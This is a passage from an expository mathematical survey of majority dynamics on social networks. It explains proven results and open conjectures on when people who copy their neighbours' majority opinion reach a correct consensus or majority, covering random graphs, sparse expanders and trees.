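| 3 | 64,000 | 53.2% |
| 4 | 475,000 | 74% |
| 5 | nearly 1,000,000 | all but perhaps one person |

In the sixth round that person also hears a correct majority, and everyone agrees. A larger initial advantage leads to agreement sooner. If signals are right 55% of the time, the correct side starts with a lead of 100,000, 84% of people are right in the second round, and practically everyone is right in the third.

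The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right. If the wrong answer had started 1,000 ahead, a million people would have agreed on it after the same six rounds. In theorems about this process, the initial majority wins whether or not it is correct. Talking therefore makes the whole population as reliable as a majority vote by secret ballot, but no more reliable. If each signal is right 50.05% of the time, the correct answer's expected lead is 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the initial majority and the final consensus are right about 84% of the time.

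### From an estimate to a proof

Benjamini, Chan and colleagues (2014) made this estimate in *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs* and identified its weakest point. The estimate treats each person's neighbours as a fresh random sample every round, but the network stays the same. Anyone who has just switched from wrong to right must have had more right neighbours than wrong ones, so their neighbours are no longer typical of the population. The person's own announcement has also influenced the neighbours they are about to listen to.

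They proved that if initial opinions are set by coin flips, everyone agrees with the initial majority after four updates with probability at least 0.4. Their proof works only when the average degree is at least a constant times √n, which is in the thousands for a million people. They conjectured that near-consensus, say 99% agreement, follows with high probability whenever the average degree grows with the population, however slowly.

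Goel and Sah (2026) report in *Majority Dynamics on Sparse Random Graphs* that Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai raised the probability from 0.4 to nearly 1 in the same range of networks. Chakraborti, Kim and colleagues (2021) then lowered the required degree from √n to about n^(2/5), apart from a logarithmic factor, in *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*. Jaffe (2025) reached n^(1/3) in *A new bound in Majority Dynamics on Random Graphs*, and Kim and Tran (2025) came within a logarithmic factor of the same value in *A new density limit for unanimity in majority dynamics on random graphs*.

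These proofs did not extend to sparser networks because they followed the random process for at most three rounds. A lead of √n has to grow until it is comparable to n, and each update multiplies it by about √d, where d is the average degree. If d = n^a, this takes about 1/a updates, so a proof for sparser networks has to follow the process for more rounds.

Goel and Sah do this for any fixed number of rounds. They group people by everything they have announced so far, which gives two groups in the first round, four in the second and eight in the third, and count how many neighbours each person has in each group. These counts are enough to work out the next round, and the network is otherwise still random. Goel and Sah prove that the lead pushes every group in the same direction, so gains in some groups are not cancelled by losses in others.

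Their theorem covers random networks whose average degree is at least n^ε for some fixed ε > 0, however small, all the way up to the complete network. If the initial lead is of the order of √n, then with high probability everyone announces the initial majority's answer by round

$$2\left\lfloor \frac1a\right\rfloor+3$$

where n^a is the average degree, for a below 1/2, and the brackets mean rounding down. The million people with 100 neighbours have a = 1/3, so the formula gives round 9, against six in the rough calculation. The extra rounds come from a cautious treatment of the end of the process. Once the minority is below a fifth of the population, each round shrinks it by a factor proportional to the average degree, because so few people can't make up half the neighbours of many others. The paper comes with a computer-checked proof in the Lean language. It doesn't say how large n has to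 be, so a million people may or may not be enough.

Copying the majority is monotone, so a larger lead can only help. The result also settles the coin-flip case that Benjamini and colleagues asked about for every network within its range, and it gives full consensus instead of 99% agreement.

### How small a lead is enough?

In dense networks, a lead far smaller than √n can win. Tran and Vu called this "the power of few." In *Reaching a Consensus on Random Networks* (2019), they considered a random network in which each pair of people has an even chance of being linked, with camps of n/2 + 6 and n/2 − 6 people. For any probability below 1, some constant lead gives the larger camp at least that chance of winning, even in a population of billions.

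In such a network everyone hears about half the population, which leaves less room for chance than a small sample does. A single update multiplies the lead by about 0.8√n. A lead of 12 votes becomes about 9.6√n, while chance moves the count by an amount on the order of √n. A lead of one vote becomes about 0.8√n, which is comparable to the effect of chance. Sah and Sawhney proved in *Majority Dynamics* that one extra voter is enough to influence the outcome, as Tran and Vu had conjectured.

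A small lead has less effect in sparse networks. With a million people and 100 neighbours each, a lead of 100 grows to about 800 after one update, which is less than the random variation of about 1,000, so the leading side is more likely to win, but far from certain. Tran and Vu's sparse version, *The "Power of Few" Phenomenon* (2023), applies to networks of n people whose average degree d is only slightly above ln n, but it requires a lead of at least 20n/d, which is 200,000 in this example. Jaffe reduced this considerably by analysing two updates instead of one.

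Jaffe's result also implies a correct consensus when the accuracy advantage δ is large enough. By Jaffe's account, Zehmakan proved that everyone ends up right, with high probability, if δ is much larger than 1/√d. Tran and Vu lowered this threshold to 1/d, and Jaffe lowered it to about d^(−3/2) in the sparser networks. With 100 neighbours, and ignoring constants, the three thresholds are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Jaffe's statement of the theorem omits the condition that δ must also be much larger than 1/√n. Otherwise the initial majority may be wrong, and the process would spread the error. For a fixed advantage such as 0.05, both conditions hold in any large enough random network whose average degree exceeds ln n by a constant factor. Farmers who update simultaneously on such a network therefore reach a correct consensus. The difficult open cases are those where people are barely more accurate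 than a coin flip.

### What remains open

Goel and Sah's theorem does not cover networks whose average degree grows more slowly than every power of n, such as (ln n)². The conjecture of Benjamini and colleagues includes these networks, but nobody has proved it for them with a lead as small as √n. Goel and Sah also think their method might handle smaller leads, but the errors in the estimates would have to shrink along with the lead.

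In the sparsest networks, the conjecture is only that people reach near-consensus, because full consensus cannot be expected. If a million people have ten neighbours on average, about 45 have none and will keep their own signals forever. Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that coin-flip opinions end up close to an even split in networks whose average degree stays fixed as the population grows.

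Full consensus provably fails in a related case, where the network is random but everyone has exactly four neighbours and counts their own opinion as a fifth vote. If signals are right between a third and two thirds of the time, a large network will, with high probability, contain closed loops of people who all start with the wrong answer. Each of them has two neighbours on the loop who agree, and their own vote makes a majority of three out of five, so they never change their minds.

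All of these estimates also assume that each person's neighbours are a fair sample of the population. Dumitriu, Juo and Wang (2026), in *Majority Dynamics on Assortative Sparse Stochastic Block Models*, studied random networks in which two camps with opposite opinions talk more among themselves than to each other. Suppose 60% of people are in the blue camp and 40% in the red, and a link within a camp is twice as likely as a link between camps. A typical red person then has four red neighbours for every three blue ones, so most of the red camp sees a red majority. Blue still wins with high probability, but the number of rounds it needs grows as a power of the population size. If the blue majority is large enough that red people typically have more blue neighbours than red ones, blue wins within three updates.

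## Which networks bring everyone to the correct answer?

When people speak one at a time, everyone ends up right only if enough of them form their opinions independently for the correct answer to take the lead. That answer must then spread through the rest of the network.

The complete network fails because a single signal decides everything. A network can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose 3,000 people live in households of three, and each person also has one friend in another household. There is a 1 in 20 chance that all three members of a household speak before any of their outside friends. The first member to speak then announces a private signal, and the other two copy it. Each member now has two neighbours at home who agree and only one outside, so none of them ever changes their announcement. With δ = 0.1, the household's answer is wrong 40% of the time. At least 2% of the households,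 or about 20 out of 1,000, therefore stay wrong forever. Most people may still be right, but the network cannot reach a consensus.

### The theorem for sparse expanders

Feldman and colleagues proved that a network reaches a correct consensus with high probability if it is a λ-expander with λ at most δ/6 and everyone has at most d neighbours, where d stays fixed as the population grows.

The number λ is defined using a matrix with one row and one column for each person. The entry for persons x and y is 1/√(d(x)d(y)) if they are neighbours, where d(x) is the degree of x, and 0 if they are not. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is 1, and the network is a λ-expander if all the others lie between −λ and λ.

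A standard result called the expander mixing lemma turns this into a statement about ties. Let the volume of a group be the sum of its members' degrees, and let e(S,T) be the number of ties running from group S to group T, counting a tie twice if both ends are in both groups. Then

$$\left|\,e(S,T)-\frac{\mathrm{vol}(S)\,\mathrm{vol}(T)}{\mathrm{vol}(\text{everyone})}\right|\;\le\;\lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(S)\,\mathrm{vol}(T)}$$

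The fraction on the left is the number of ties expected if people formed them at random, so λ limits how far the ties between any two groups can depart from a random pattern. In particular, at most a share of about λ of a small group's ties can be within the group. In the households of three, two thirds of each household's ties are within the household, while the theorem with δ = 0.1 allows only one sixtieth.

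The lemma also rules out dominant hubs. If S and T both consist of the same one person, e(S,T) is zero because nobody is their own neighbour. The lemma then implies that this person's share of the total volume is at most λ.

### Phase one: the correct answer takes the lead

The proof has two phases. The first covers the time until nearly everyone has spoken and shows that the correct answer is clearly ahead by then.

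By the theorem of Mossel and colleagues, every announcement is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. The remaining danger is that a few early signals have influenced too many people. Feldman and colleagues rule this out by tracing announcements backwards, as described earlier.

In the first run of the six farmers, for example, Ben had heard only Ada when he spoke at step 2, and Ella had heard only Finn when she spoke at step 4. Their announcements were independent because Ben's could depend only on Ada's signal and his own, and Ella's only on Finn's and her own. Dan spoke at step 5 after hearing both Ben and Ella, so his announcement could depend on five of the six signals.

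Consider a large network of n people with at most d neighbours each. Working backwards, the group of people whose signals could matter grows by one whenever the person drawn is a neighbour of someone already in it. A group of i people has at most about id neighbours, so the average wait for the next member is at least about n/(id) steps. This minimum wait shortens as the group grows, so growth can be exponential, with an expected size of at most e^(dt) after t turns per person. After one turn per person, the expected size is at most about 20 with three neighbours each and about 22,000 with ten.

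Two people's groups, each with at most x members, can't overlap if the people are more than 2x links apart. At most d^(2x) people lie within that distance of anyone, a tiny share of a large enough population, so most pairs of announcements are independent. Feldman and colleagues conclude that with high probability the people announcing the right answer hold at least 1/2 + δ/2 of the total volume. They use volume, which weights people by their number of neighbours, because a person with twenty neighbours is heard by twice as many people as a person with ten.

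Phase one has to last long enough for nearly everyone to speak, and by then the groups may be enormous. If everyone has ten neighbours and δ = 0.1, the proof allows at most one person in 400 to be silent at the end of the phase, so the phase must last about six turns per person. By then a group could have e^60 members, and two groups that large can be expected to have no members in common only if the population exceeds about 10^52.

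The published guarantee uses a cruder count and improves extremely slowly as the population grows. A population of a million would have to grow to about 10^83, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, to cut the guarantee's limit on the chance of failure to a quarter.

### Phase two: the lead spreads to everyone

Phase two starts with the correct answer ahead and shows that it stays ahead until everyone has adopted it.

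Let B be the group of people who are currently announcing the wrong answer or haven't spoken. Let B′ be the people who would announce the wrong answer if the next draw fell on them. Anyone in B′ must have at least half their neighbours in B, since otherwise they would hear a majority for the right answer. If B holds a share b of the total volume, with b below 1/2, then a random pattern of ties would give a person in B′ only a share b of neighbours in B. Everyone in B′ is therefore an exception to the random pattern, and the mixing lemma limits how many exceptions there can be:

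$$\mathrm{vol}(B')\;\le\;\left(\frac{\lambda}{\tfrac12-b}\right)^{2}\mathrm{vol}(B)$$

Suppose a million people all have the same degree, with δ = 0.1 and λ = 1/60. At the start of phase two, B contains at most 45% of them, or 450,000. The fraction in brackets is then 1/3, so at most a ninth of 450,000, or 50,000 people, would announce the wrong answer if chosen. The other 400,000 or more would announce the right answer.

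The lead could still shrink through bad luck, so Feldman and colleagues check what happens if B grows to 47.5%. The fraction in brackets is then 2/3, so B′ is at most 4/9 the size of B, or about 211,000 people against 475,000. Anyone in both groups would keep the same answer if chosen. Among the rest, at least 2.25 times as many people would move to the right answer as away from it.

The size of the correct side therefore behaves like a biased random walk, in which each change adds a person with probability at least 9/13 (69%) and removes one with probability at most 4/13 (31%). The correct side can fall from 55% to 52.5% only if its losses exceed its gains by 25,000 people. The chance that this ever happens is at most (4/9)^25,000, a decimal that begins with more than 8,000 zeros.

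As long as B has any members, someone in B would switch to the right answer if chosen. So the process can't stop before everyone is right, and since it must stop eventually, it ends in a correct consensus.

When degrees vary, a single change can move the volume by up to d, so Feldman and colleagues use a more cautious version of the same argument. Their upper bound on the probability of failure in this phase is 4n·e^(−δn/48d²), which shrinks exponentially as the population grows. The overall guarantee improves slowly only because of phase one.

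### How strict the conditions are

In a large network where everyone has d neighbours, λ cannot be much smaller than 2/√d, so the condition λ ≤ δ/6 requires d to be at least about 144/δ². That is 14,400 neighbours each when δ = 0.1, and 57,600 when δ = 0.05. But Feldman and colleagues note that the argument for phase one works only if d is small compared with ln ln n. For a billion people ln ln n is about 3, and no population that could exist meets both requirements.

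The condition on λ also rules out ordinary groups of friends. If five friends all know one another, each has four ties inside the group, and with λ = 1/60 each needs at least about 240 ties in total. Feldman and colleagues motivate the condition by observing that small social networks tend to split into separate communities, while large ones are less divided. That observation concerns bottlenecks between big groups, but a network without them can still have a λ far above 1/60.

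The condition is so strict because the proof relies on nearly everyone hearing a correct majority straight away. Someone with d neighbours hears a sample of the population, and chance moves the balance of that sample by about 1/√d. The expansion condition makes this variation small compared with the lead. But a lead can also grow when most people are only slightly more likely than not to hear a correct majority, as it does on random networks with simultaneous updating.

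Results for related processes suggest that far fewer neighbours would be enough. *Majority dynamics on random graphs* (2023) describes a theorem for simultaneous updating in networks where everyone has d neighbours. The theorem requires λ to be at most 3/16, and this limit is the same for every δ that is at least a constant times 1/√d. Random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours can meet the limit with a little over 110 neighbours each.

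Gheissari, Sly and Sohn (2025), in *Rapid phase ordering for Ising and Potts dynamics on random regular graphs*, study the Ising model, a physics model of magnets, on random networks with as few as seven neighbours per person. Applied to opinions, the model has people speak at random times and usually follow the majority of their neighbours, but sometimes go against it, mostly when the majority is narrow. If these errors are rare enough, a sufficiently large early lead brings most people to the leading answer. This takes a number of turns per person proportional to ln n, and the required lead shrinks towards zero as the number of neighbours grows. Because of the errors, the process never reaches full consensus or stabilises. Everyone's opinion is public from the start, so the result applies to phase two and doesn't show whether the early lead is correct.

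### Sparse random networks

Mohan and Prałat proved a correct consensus under more realistic conditions. Their random networks have no fixed limit on degrees. The average degree, about np, need only be at least slightly more than ln n, which is about 14 for a million people, and a share of the population that shrinks toward zero as the population grows. Below ln n, some people very probably have no neighbours, and they keep their own signals forever.

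The proof establishes a lead for the correct answer using only the first few speakers, who are too scattered to have heard one another. Suppose that a million people have 100 neighbours each on average and that δ = 0.1.

The opening phase lasts for δ/(2p) steps, which here is 500. Even the last of these speakers has, on average, only 0.05 neighbours who have already spoken. About 12 of the 500 will have heard somebody, and the rest announce their own signals. If all 12 are wrong, we should still expect about 292 of the 500 announcements (58%) to be right. The correct answer is already very likely to win in the end, although only one person in 2,000 has spoken.

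During the middle phase, most speakers are still speaking for the first time, but more and more of them have heard a neighbour or two. Mohan and Prałat show that copying doesn't dilute the lead, by working out how often a newcomer is right given the number of neighbours who have already spoken. The figures below are for the case where 55% of the announcements so far are right.

| Neighbours who have already spoken | Chance that the newcomer announces the right answer |
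|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 4 | 61% |

A newcomer who has heard exactly one neighbour repeats that neighbour's answer, and so is right no more often than the average speaker before them. A newcomer who has heard two neighbours gets conflicting answers about half the time and then uses a private signal, which is right 60% of the time. The share of newcomers who have heard exactly one neighbour never exceeds about 37%, so newcomers overall are right slightly more than 55% of the time, and the correct answer keeps its lead.

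In the final phase, everyone who speaks for the first time has heard a large sample. If the average degree is much larger than ln n, these samples are big enough that, with high probability, no newcomer hears a wrong majority. The newcomers soon outnumber the early speakers in everybody's neighbourhood. Early speakers who were wrong then correct themselves at their next turn, and nobody announces the wrong answer again.

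The process therefore ends when the last person speaks for the first time. For a million people, this takes about 14 million steps on average, and no process of this kind could reach consensus sooner.

The argument depends on people getting more than one turn. *Enabling Asymptotic Truth Learning in a Social Network* (2024) lets each person speak only once, and measures success by the expected share of people who are right. In one version, people follow the majority among their own signal and their neighbours' announcements. Someone with ten neighbours has a 1 in 11 chance of speaking before all of them, and is then wrong with probability 1/2 − δ. If everyone has ten neighbours and δ = 0.1, at least 3.6% of people will be wrong on average, however large the population is. On a star, about half the leaves speak before the centre, so about 20% of all leaves are permanently wrong. If people on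 a star with 1,000 leaves can speak again, the expected share of wrong announcements at the end is about 1.2%.

If the average degree is only slightly above ln n, the proven time to consensus is longer. Some people have only one or two neighbours, so their announcements depend on a very small sample. Mohan and Prałat prove that such people are almost never within two links of each other, so all their neighbours are well connected. In every batch of 2n ln n steps, the number of well-connected people with the wrong answer falls by at least a factor of (ln ln n)^(1/4). That factor grows without limit, but for a million people it is only about 1.27. Once all the well-connected people are right, the rest copy them. This gives a correct consensus within a constant times n(ln n)²/ln ln n steps. Nobody knows whether the extra time is necessary, or whether the process here too ends as soon as the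 last person has spoken.

### Dense random networks

The result changes if the average degree is a fixed share of the population, however large the population is. Mohan and Prałat prove that everyone then ends up wrong with a probability of at least

$$\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right)p^{1/p}$$

If half of all pairs are linked and δ = 0.1, this is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%.

The proof asks how likely it is that everyone copies the first speaker. The second speaker does so if the two are neighbours, which has probability p. The third has two chances of being a neighbour of someone who has spoken, and both earlier speakers agree, so the third copies them with probability 1 − (1−p)². In general, a newcomer who follows i speakers finds no neighbour among them with probability (1−p)^i. If this never happens, the whole population repeats one person's signal. With p = 1/2 the chance of this is

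$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\tfrac{15}{16}\times\cdots\approx 0.289$$

The first speaker is wrong 40% of the time, which leads to a wrong consensus with probability 11.6%. Mohan and Prałat replace the infinite product with p^(1/p), which is simpler and slightly smaller.

A large population doesn't help because nearly all of the risk comes from the first few speakers. After ten people have spoken, the chance that a newcomer has heard none of them is less than 1 in 1,000.

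Density matters so much because it affects how many people speak before any of their neighbours, and these people always state their own signals. The t-th person to speak is one of them with probability (1−p)^(t−1), so in a large population their expected number is about 1/p. Since the average degree is about np, this is roughly the population divided by the average degree.

If everyone is connected to half the population, about two people speak before any of their neighbours, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. If a million people have 100 neighbours each, about 10,000 people speak before any of their neighbours. Mohan and Prałat's condition is that the average number of neighbours be a share of the population that shrinks toward zero as the population grows, which is equivalent to requiring the number of these early speakers to grow without limit.

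| Probability p of each link | Average neighbours among 10,001 people | People who speak before any neighbour | Guaranteed minimum chance of a wrong consensus (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 1.1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 5 | 0.013% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.000000004% |

The last column falls much faster than the actual probability of a wrong consensus. It counts only the runs in which everyone copies the first speaker, which almost never happens when p = 0.1. With that p, about ten people speak before any of their neighbours do. If each is wrong 40% of the time, more than half of ten such people are wrong in one case out of six. Later speakers mostly copy what they hear, so a wrong consensus is probably billions of times more likely than the guaranteed minimum.

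For a real community, the number of independent first opinions is therefore a better guide than whether the network counts as sparse. Among 1,001 farmers with ten neighbours each, about 100 speak before any of their neighbours do. If each has 100 neighbours, only about ten do, so a few wrong first opinions could mislead the whole group, as in a dense network.

Mohan and Prałat expect that everyone in a dense random network always ends up agreeing, but they have proved only that a correct consensus and a wrong one each have a positive probability. The closest result they cite, by Schoenebeck and Yu, shows that consensus follows in these networks when everyone has a public opinion from the start and people break ties at random. The exact probability that the consensus is correct is also unknown.

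### Two conjectures

In the theorem for sparse expanders, each condition does separate work. The limit on degrees produces the correct lead in phase one, and expansion spreads it in phase two. Feldman and colleagues therefore conjectured that each condition has a consequence of its own:

- If nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the process ends in a correct majority with high probability.
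- If the network expands strongly enough, the process ends in a consensus with high probability, though the consensus may be wrong.

Together, the conjectures would imply that everyone reaches the correct answer on strongly expanding networks of bounded degree, because if everyone agrees and the majority is correct, then everyone is correct.

One of the two steps needed to prove the conjecture about degrees is done. Phase one doesn't use expansion, so it shows that a correct majority exists at an early stage in any large network of bounded degree. Nobody has shown that later copying can't destroy that majority. Feldman and colleagues proved that it survives on a ring, where the road blocks protect it. They suspect that a weaker sparsity condition would be enough, requiring only that the ties can be divided among a small number of trees. This would allow hubs such as the centre of a star.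 The simplest case is Bahrani and colleagues' conjecture that every large tree ends in a correct majority. A low average degree is not enough, because a tightly connected group inside the network can mislead everyone else.

When everyone has the same number of neighbours, phase two supplies most of the argument for the conjecture about expansion. The calculation above, with 475,000 people on the wrong side and at most 211,000 who would announce the wrong answer, does not depend on d. It applies to the complete network as well as to a sparse one, and to a wrong majority as well as to a right one. *Expansion and Consensus for Social Networks* (Collina and Zuo, 2018), a student paper with some rough arithmetic, gives a proof of this kind. It bounds the chance of failure by 16n·e^(−δn/128), which is about 5% for 20,000 people when δ = 0.1. Phase two does not apply while announcements are close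 to an even split, and a proof that one answer always gains a clear lead is missing.

Networks with unequal degrees are harder to handle. Collina and Zuo argue that phase two can fail if the network contains a hub linked to everyone. Suppose 1,000 people each have nine neighbours besides the hub. The hub and 478 people announce one answer, and the other 522 announce the other. Because the hub has so many ties, its side has 52.5% of the volume but only a minority of the people. When the hub's turn comes, it hears 522 against 478 and changes sides, and the answer that was behind by volume can go on to win.

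But the example doesn't satisfy the theorem's expansion condition. The hub must hold at least δ/2 of the total volume for its side to lead by volume while trailing in numbers. By the mixing lemma, no one can hold more than a δ/6 share in a network where λ is at most δ/6. Collina and Zuo only checked the expansion of such networks numerically and extrapolated from the pattern. Strongly expanding networks with very unequal degrees therefore remain an open case.

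Neither conjecture appears to have been proved or refuted by December 2026. Recent advances concern related problems. Mohan and Prałat's theorem covers random networks, where each person's neighbours are a fair sample of the population, but the conjectures also cover networks deliberately designed to be difficult. Goel and Sah's result on random networks applies only to simultaneous updating, which needs no phase one.

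## Can most people end up right without everyone agreeing?

Suppose a company has a chief executive and five levels of employees below, and every manager leads ten people. The company then has 111,111 employees, and 100,000 of them manage nobody. If people discuss a question only with their own manager and the people they manage, the network is a tree, meaning there is only one route between any two employees.

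The consensus theorem for sparse expanders does not cover this company or any other tree. It requires λ to be at most δ/6, but in every tree λ has its largest possible value, 1, because people on even levels have ties only to people on odd levels. The company has bottlenecks, since each division of 11,111 people has a single tie to the rest of it. Some trees, such as the star, also have hubs with more ties than the theorem allows.

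Trees can also contain groups that stay wrong permanently, like the road blocks on a line. If a manager on the lowest management level announces a wrong signal before hearing anyone, and one team member copies it, the manager's boss can at most create a tie, so the whole team stays wrong. This will almost certainly happen somewhere in a large company, so the most one can hope for is a correct majority.

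Bahrani and colleagues prove that two families of trees reach a correct majority when people update one at a time. They show that most people are right early on, and that by then nearly everyone has stopped changing their mind.

### How a correct majority forms

By the theorem of Mossel and colleagues, everyone who has spoken is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. After T steps, a share of about e^(−T/n) of the n people have not spoken yet. The average number of right announcements is therefore at least (1/2 + δ − e^(−T/n))n. The actual number is close to this average if most pairs of announcements depend on different signals, as in the earlier calculation with Chebyshev's inequality. Bahrani and colleagues show that this is true in any tree for up to

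$$T=\frac{n\ln n}{32\,\ln\ln n}$$

steps.

If two people are at least ln n/(8 ln ln n) links apart, a signal can affect both of their announcements only if it travels at least half the route between them. A signal takes n steps per link on average, so covering that distance would take about twice the available time. The chance that it does so in time shrinks exponentially with the distance.

People closer together than this could easily influence each other, unless someone on the route between them blocks it. In the following tree, Hana has seven neighbours, five of whom have no other ties.

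```
              Mia   Ned   Ola   Pia   Rob
                \     \    |    /     /
                 \     \   |   /     /
Ivo ---- Jan ------------ Hana ------------ Kim ---- Lea
```

Ivo, Jan and Ola have wrong signals, and the others have right ones. Ivo speaks first and announces the wrong answer, and Jan repeats it. Hana's five other neighbours, on the top row, speak before she does, so they all announce their own signals, four right and one wrong. Hana hears four right answers and two wrong ones, and announces the right answer. Kim copies Hana, and Lea copies Kim.

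Hana would have announced the right answer, by four votes to three, even if Jan and Kim had both been telling her the wrong one. Once Ola has copied her, the vote is five to two. So nothing in Ivo's branch can change what Kim hears. Without the five people on the top row, Hana would have copied Jan, and Ivo's mistake would have reached Lea.

Ivo and Jan stay wrong. Jan hears one answer from Ivo and the other from Hana, and falls back on a wrong signal. The process stabilises with eight people right and two wrong.

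When a well-connected person fails to block influence, it is mainly because they spoke too early, as with the centre of a star. If Hana had 1,000 neighbours on the top row and δ were 0.1, her first announcement would be wrong only about 2.2% of the time, even if Jan and Kim always told her the wrong answer. Bahrani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − c/d, a person with d neighbours announces the right answer at every turn for a time that grows exponentially with d, where c depends only on δ. This holds even if the two neighbours on the route are always wrong.

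Several moderately connected people on a route can be as effective as one hub, because the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances. The proof therefore multiplies the degrees of everyone on the route, including the two people at its ends. If the product is more than √n, those two people's announcements depend on different signals with probability at least 1 − n^(−1/16).

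The remaining pairs are few and close together, with the degrees on the route between them multiplying to at most √n. If a walker starts at one person and keeps stepping to a random neighbour, the chance that the walker goes straight to a given person and then immediately turns back is 1 divided by the product of the degrees on the route. The walker can turn back for the first time in only one place, so these chances add up to at most 1. Each person therefore has at most √n others with a product that small, which among a million people is at most about one pair in a thousand.

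Together, the three cases show that with high probability a share of at least

$$\frac12+\frac\delta2-e^{-T/n}$$

of the people are announcing the right answer after T steps. With δ = 0.1, this exceeds one half only after three turns per person. For a million people, the proof covers only a sixth of a turn per person, when about 85% of them are still silent. It covers three turns only for populations above about 10^267. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a real company, although the blocking it describes happens in trees of any size.

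### Why the edges settle early

Later copying could still undo the correct majority. To rule this out, Bahrani and colleagues choose one person as the root of the tree. Everyone else's parent is their neighbour on the way to the root, and their other neighbours are their children.

A person is finalised if they will never change their announcement again. A person is nearly finalised if, until they are finalised, they change their announcement only to match their parent's.

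Someone with no team is nearly finalised as soon as they have spoken, because they hear only their boss. Once a manager has spoken after every member of their team has, team members can change between the manager's turns only by copying the manager. These changes can only add support for the manager's current answer, so only the boss can make the manager switch. If the manager announces the opposite of what the boss is saying, the manager is finalised, because the boss's opposition was too weak and the team's support can only grow.

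The same reasoning then applies to the boss, and so on up the tree. A person is nearly finalised once everyone below them has spoken in order, from the bottom level up. Suppose each level gets its own stage, averaging s turns per person. The chance that someone gets no turn during their level's stage is at most e^(−s) times the number of people involved. For a department head with ten managers and a hundred team members, three stages averaging ten turns per person are enough for everyone to speak in order with probability at least about 99.5%.

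People near the root have to wait for more levels, but there are few of them. In the company, 99.9% of people are on the bottom three levels.

Being nearly finalised is not enough, because a whole department could still follow its head from the right answer to the wrong one. The rest of the proof therefore uses the shape of the tree to find people who are finalised.

### Popular members and balanced hierarchies

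A preferential attachment tree grows one member at a time. Each newcomer links to one existing member, and a member with twice as many links is twice as likely to be chosen.

In a large tree of this kind, nearly everyone belongs to a small group, only a few levels deep, whose top member is a child of a well-connected early member. With high probability, this early member announces the right answer at every turn until the process ends, and so is finalised the first time they speak. The group below is soon nearly finalised. Because the parent of its top member is already finalised, the group has nobody left to follow, so it soon settles too. This argument also needs an enormous population, because the proof guarantees only that the early member has at least (ln n)^(1/64) links, which is 1.04 for a million people.

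In a balanced tree, everyone above the bottom level has the same number of children, M, as in the company. If M is larger than ln n, any two people have a well-connected person on the route between them who blocks influence until the very end. The argument for the early majority then works for the final majority too.

With smaller teams, Bahrani and colleagues count how many people are finalised, meaning that they will never change their announcement. They show that a nearly finalised manager soon has about half of their children finalised. Suppose fewer than half are. If all the other children agree with the manager, they are a majority of the manager's neighbours, so neither they nor the manager will ever change. If one of them disagrees, that child will copy the manager on their next turn. The extra vote finalises the manager because it cancels out any change by the manager's boss.

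Everyone below a finalised person soon settles too. Each level therefore reduces the share of unsettled people by at least a third, so this share shrinks to zero as the tree grows.

For both families, Bahrani and colleagues conclude that with high probability the process stabilises in a correct majority. Within n ln n/(32 ln ln n) steps, while the correct majority is still guaranteed, all but a vanishing share of people are finalised, and the rest are too few to overturn it. The paper's abstract gives a multiple of n ln n/ln ln n as the time for the process to stabilise, but some people have still not spoken by then, so this is only the time by which the majority is safe.

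### The conjecture for every tree

Bahrani and colleagues conjecture that every tree ends in a correct majority with high probability. An early correct majority exists in any tree, so the conjecture would follow from a proof that this majority lasts. Their method requires either that most people have few others below them or that well-connected people block the path of influence. In an irregular tree with long branches, many people may still be open to influence when the early majority is no longer guaranteed.

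A counterexample would have to be unusual, because a large part of the population would have to be wrong together. That would require some signals to influence people far away, despite everyone in between who might block them.

The conjecture still appears to be open. Mohan and Prałat describe the 2020 result as covering certain tree structures. The closest recent work is *Majority dynamics on finite trees* (Benjamini, Zakharov and Zhukovskii, 2025), which studies simultaneous updating when opinions start as coin flips and everyone has an odd number of neighbours. In a balanced tree of diameter D where everyone above the bottom level has three neighbours, the process can take as many as D − 3 rounds, but with random starting opinions it typically takes between D/4 and D/3. Such a tree with 786,430 people has a diameter of 36, so the process takes at most 33 rounds and typically between 9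 and 12.

An opinion travels through such a tree only if the people along its route change one after another, and people who have already settled stop it. Distant people therefore have little effect on each other's final opinions, and the two sides end up almost equal in size. This doesn't resolve the conjecture, because here private signals aren't biased towards the truth and everyone speaks from the start. But if distant people also had little influence on each other when signals are biased towards the truth, the same pair-counting argument as before would give a correct majority.

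*Zero-temperature Glauber dynamics on the 3-regular tree and the median process* (Damron and Sen, 2019) studies one-at-a-time updating on an infinite tree where everyone has three neighbours. It shows that each person changes their opinion only finitely often, and that the correlation between two people's final opinions shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. The model assumes that everyone has already announced an opinion at the start, so it leaves out the initial silence that lets one early speaker mislead others.

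### How accurate must people be for everyone to agree?

Disagreement can also last on the infinite tree, without any teams at the bottom. If everyone has three neighbours, people in an endless chain who agree never change their answer, because each hears two supporters and at most one opponent. Damron and Sen prove that everyone joins such a chain after a finite time. They cite a proof by Howard that both answers survive forever if signals are only slightly better than coin flips. The signal accuracy needed for everyone to agree is above 50% and at most about 93%.

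*Majority dynamics on trees and the dynamic cavity method* (Kanoria and Montanari, 2009) studies the same question when everyone updates at the same time. It calculates accuracy advantages below which wrong answers persist forever, and estimates the actual threshold by simulating random networks of up to 50,000 people in which everyone has the same number of neighbours.

| Neighbours per person | Wrong answers survive if δ is below | Threshold in simulations |
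|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.287 | 0.29 |
| 4 | no positive bound | 0 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| 6 | no positive bound | 0 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

With three neighbours, people need to be right about 79% of the time on their own for everyone to end up right, but with seven, 50.5% is enough. Kanoria and Montanari prove that the threshold falls faster than any power of the number of neighbours. As on random networks, each round multiplies a small lead by roughly the square root of that number.

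Copying creates the endless chains that let wrong answers persist, and this takes a few rounds. When each person has three neighbours and δ = 0.1, someone in a chain of wrong initial signals has on average only 0.8 further neighbours with wrong signals, so the chain soon ends.

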